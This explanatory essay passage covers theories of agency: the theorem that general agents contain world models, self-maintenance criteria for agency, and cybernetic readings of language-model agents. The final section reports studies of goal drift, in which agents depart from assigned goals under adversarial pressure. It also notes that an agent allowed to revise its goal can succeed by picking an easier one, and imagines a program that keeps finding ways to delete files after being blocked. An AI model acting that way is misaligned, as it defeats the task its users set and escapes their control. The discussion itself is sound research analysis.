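Suppose a button opens a door seven times in ten, and an agent knows this but an observer doesn't. The observer asks the agent to press the button ten times and to choose at the start whether to aim for at most *r* openings or more than *r*. When *r* is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 0.35, so a competent agent chooses "more than 6". When *r* is 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it chooses "at most 7". From this switch, the observer can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. Repeating this for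 every action and outcome gives a complete table of how often each action leads to each outcome, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. Let *n* be the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and suppose that on every such goal its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible. If the true probability of an outcome is *P*, the observer's estimate is wrong by at most

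√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

With *P* = 0.7 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when *n* = 101 and about 0.007 when *n* = 10,001. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models, even if they often fail. Their models can still be poor for very rare events, because the error can be large compared with a tiny probability.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules do not change, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent sees the whole state and does not choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions, so randomising does not let an agent avoid learning about its environment. For a randomising agent, the new proof requires *δ* to be below a half, and the observer's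 estimate is less accurate. The paper also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. The extracted models were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

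An agent that only has to achieve something with its next action is an exception. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, and Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover a useful estimate of that probability from its choices. Simple reactive machines could therefore work without world models, but *General agents contain world models* explicitly challenges Brooks's hope that robots could become generally intelligent without them.

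The theorem is also stronger than Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, in which a "model" could be a rule that always takes the same action. But it shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model. A system that looked up the right move for every goal and history in a table would contain a world model in this sense without using it to plan, and Richens and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

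The proof also does not settle what an agent is, because it assumes a system that somebody can give goals. The agent in the proof is a fixed rule suited to one unchanging environment, and such a rule may not be an agent under the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues. Jonathan Richens co-wrote both papers and the one by Abel and colleagues, so the definition is not yet settled even within one research group.

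### Systems that keep themselves going

Hans Jonas had argued that only something that must act to keep existing can have purposes of its own. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described such systems more precisely in the early 1970s. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if its processes make the parts that carry out those processes, along with a boundary that holds them together. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, which keeps the chemicals close enough to react.

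Maturana had worked with McCulloch and Pitts, both of the Macy group, on a 1959 study of the frog's eye. But he and Varela at first denied that living things have purposes, which they thought belonged only to an observer's description. Varela changed his mind in a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber that drew on Jonas.

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde turned this line of thought into three conditions for agency:

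1. Individuality: the system is distinct from its surroundings, and its own activity makes it so.
2. Interactional asymmetry: the system is a source of its interaction with its surroundings and is not merely pushed about by them.
3. Normativity: its actions can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, drives its own motors and uses the sugar to rebuild both. If it keeps swimming the wrong way, it falls apart, so there is a right and a wrong way for it to swim even though no designer set that standard. A thermostat fails the first and third, because a factory made its case and a householder chose its temperature.

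The third condition, normativity, is easy to weaken. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) takes it to mean that specific goals guide the system's behaviour, and allows the user to supply those goals. The paper concludes, partly on this basis, that software built on large models shows the highest level of agency so far observed in artificial intelligence. That software fails the condition if normativity instead requires a system to maintain itself.

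In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) think that even self-maintenance is not enough to make a system an agent. They distinguish four properties that other theories tend to conflate. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that channel its own processes, such as enzymes and membranes. It is goal-directed if its activity favours its own survival. It becomes an agent when it also changes how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. It is open-ended if it can remake the standards and means by which it survives.

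The gut bacterium *E. coli* may illustrate the step from goal-directedness to agency. As it travels through the gut, it meets the sugar lactose before the sugar maltose. Lactose switches on some of its genes for using maltose, which prepares the cell for food that has not yet arrived. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had also ranked behaviour by how far it predicts, but in their scheme a machine built by somebody else could reach the highest rank.

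López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that the definitions of Ashby and of Barandiaran and colleagues are too broad, because a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all return to a stable state. This criticism is fair to Ashby but less fair to Barandiaran and colleagues, whose 2009 paper required the standard of success to come from the system itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson also object that theories in which any system that stays near its expected states is an agent would include pendulums and power grids. Their own theory is still a research programme, and the signs it gives experimenters to look for are provisional.

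It is unclear how much of itself a system must make to count as an agent. A program could earn money online to rent the computers it runs on, and stop running if it earned too little. It wouldn't make its own chips, but people also need things they can't make, such as vitamin C. A defender of self-maintenance could reply that an organism makes the machinery that uses its supplies, whereas the program only rents machinery made by others. This difference is real, but it seems to be one of degree.

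Self-maintenance tests also exclude systems that people have good reason to call agents. If a program is deleting someone's files, that person wants to know whether it will find another way in when they block the first. The causal test is directly relevant to that question, unlike a test of whether the program makes its own parts.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or searching the web, and receives the results in a loop. Assuming that it has a goal is useful, because people can predict a coding agent's next steps much better by supposing that it is trying to make the tests pass than by inspecting the billions of numbers in its model. A language-model agent does not build or repair itself, so it fails the self-maintenance test.

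For the causal test, an experimenter could swap two commands, so that the one for copying a file deletes it. An agent that sees the results can notice the change and adjust its method, while a model that never sees them will carry on as before. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that a model on its own is open-loop, meaning that it gets no feedback from its actions. The surrounding program, called the harness, supplies the feedback and the memory.

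Miehling and colleagues use a stricter version of the causal test, which also requires a system to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. They exclude the thermostat and say that language models represent only correlations between prompts and responses. That rating, from early 2025, suits a model that only answers questions, but a coding agent that changes one line, runs the program again and compares the results is carrying out an experiment.

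Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, instead distinguishes a new kind of agency, in which a system works out a course of action that nobody listed beforehand. Language-model agents do this. Some programs use textbook negative feedback to keep a group of servers in a chosen state, detecting deviations and correcting them, but Foster excludes these because people wrote the corrections in advance. He accepts that the language model itself is a fixed function while it runs, so his distinction concerns how much the designers had to know. Ashby was interested in machines that find their own settings for the same reason.

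*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to apply cybernetics to these systems. It is a position paper that derives six design principles from classical cybernetics. They treat the text in the model's context window as the state of the system, the model as the regulator and the results of its actions as feedback. One failure they describe is "feedback blindness", in which a model ignores an error that a tool has just returned and repeats its earlier plan. They propose making the model acknowledge each result before it plans the next step.

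Another of their principles comes from Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. If a program can break in eight ways, each needing a different repair, and an agent knows only two repairs, then at least four different outcomes remain however well it chooses. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows how to count the ways a website can surprise an agent, and without that number the law implies little more than that an agent needs the right tools.

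Other researchers use the same vocabulary differently. *CyberCorrect* (2026) describes a language model that revises its own answers, with a separate detector that finds errors and a controller that writes instructions for correcting them. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) surveys the use of language models in physical control systems and networks.

| Paper | Role of the language model | What keeps the system on course |
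|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Regulator | The model, as it responds to results |
| *CyberCorrect* | Plant, the thing under control | The error detector and correction controller |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | Open-loop component | The harness |
| *Large Language Models in the Loop* | Slow supervisor that adjusts objectives | An ordinary controller underneath |

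Differences between the systems explain part of the disagreement. But Wang and colleagues and the harness paper describe much the same kind of program and put the controller in different places. A vocabulary that fits both placements so far mainly redescribes these systems.

Such terms begin to explain something when they come with quantities. *CyberCorrect* uses "overshoot" for a correction that damages something that was right. Suppose an answer contains 100 statements, and each round of self-correction repairs 80 per cent of the wrong ones but spoils 5 per cent of the right ones. An answer with 10 errors will have about 6.5 after one round, then 6, and will settle near 5.9. An answer that starts with 3 errors gets worse, with about 5.5 after one round. In general, if each round repairs a share *a* of the errors and spoils a share *b* of the correct statements, the share of errors settles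 at *b*/(*a* + *b*). Rounds after the first few make little difference, so an engineer who wants better answers has to improve the detector. This calculation assumes that the rates stay constant, which researchers would have to check.

*CyberCorrect* also shows why the analogy with a thermostat is incomplete. A thermostat compares a reading with a stored temperature. The target here is an answer without errors, but the detector has to find errors without having the correct answer to compare against. The system can therefore settle on a wrong answer if the detector misses the mistake.

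Engineers also value control theory for its guarantees that a system will not run out of control. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for agents inside feedback loops but leaves more complete guarantees of stability to later work. *Large Language Models in the Loop* identifies the lack of any bound on how wrong a language model can be as the central gap in the field. Engineers can use an amplifier's gain to predict when it will howl, but they have no comparable number for a language model.

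### Drift away from the assigned goal

The best evidence so far concerns goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal it was given. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured how far agents moved from a neutral baseline when they met competing goals, or after they had pursued another goal as a means to the one they were given. All the agents drifted more in long tasks that required them to adapt and put them under adversarial pressure, though some held to their goals much better than others. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on the earlier paper's code, also concludes that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

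Wang and colleagues describe drift as a failure of homeostasis. As results and error messages accumulate, the original task becomes a shrinking part of the model's input. They propose a fast loop that keeps the agent on its goal, partly by repeating the task at intervals, and a slower loop that revises the goal or brings in a person if the agent keeps drifting.

Wang and colleagues present the two loops as an application of Ashby's ultrastability. But when the homeostat failed, it changed its connections and kept the same limits for its essential variables, whereas their slow loop can change the limits themselves. A thermostat built this way might fail to reach 20 degrees and lower its target to 15. Sometimes a task does need revising, but an agent that may rewrite its goal after repeated failure can also succeed just by choosing an easier one. Asking a person avoids this problem, and under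 Ashby's principle the agent should change its methods first.

Arike and colleagues found evidence for a somewhat different cause of drift. The further the agents got into a long text, the more readily they continued patterns in it. An agent that has spent fifty steps on a secondary goal may carry on because its record is full of such steps. In cybernetic terms this would be positive feedback, since each step makes another like it more likely. Repeating the task should bring the agent back if the task has become diluted, but may do little if the agent is copying its earlier steps. In that case, deleting the record of those steps should work better.
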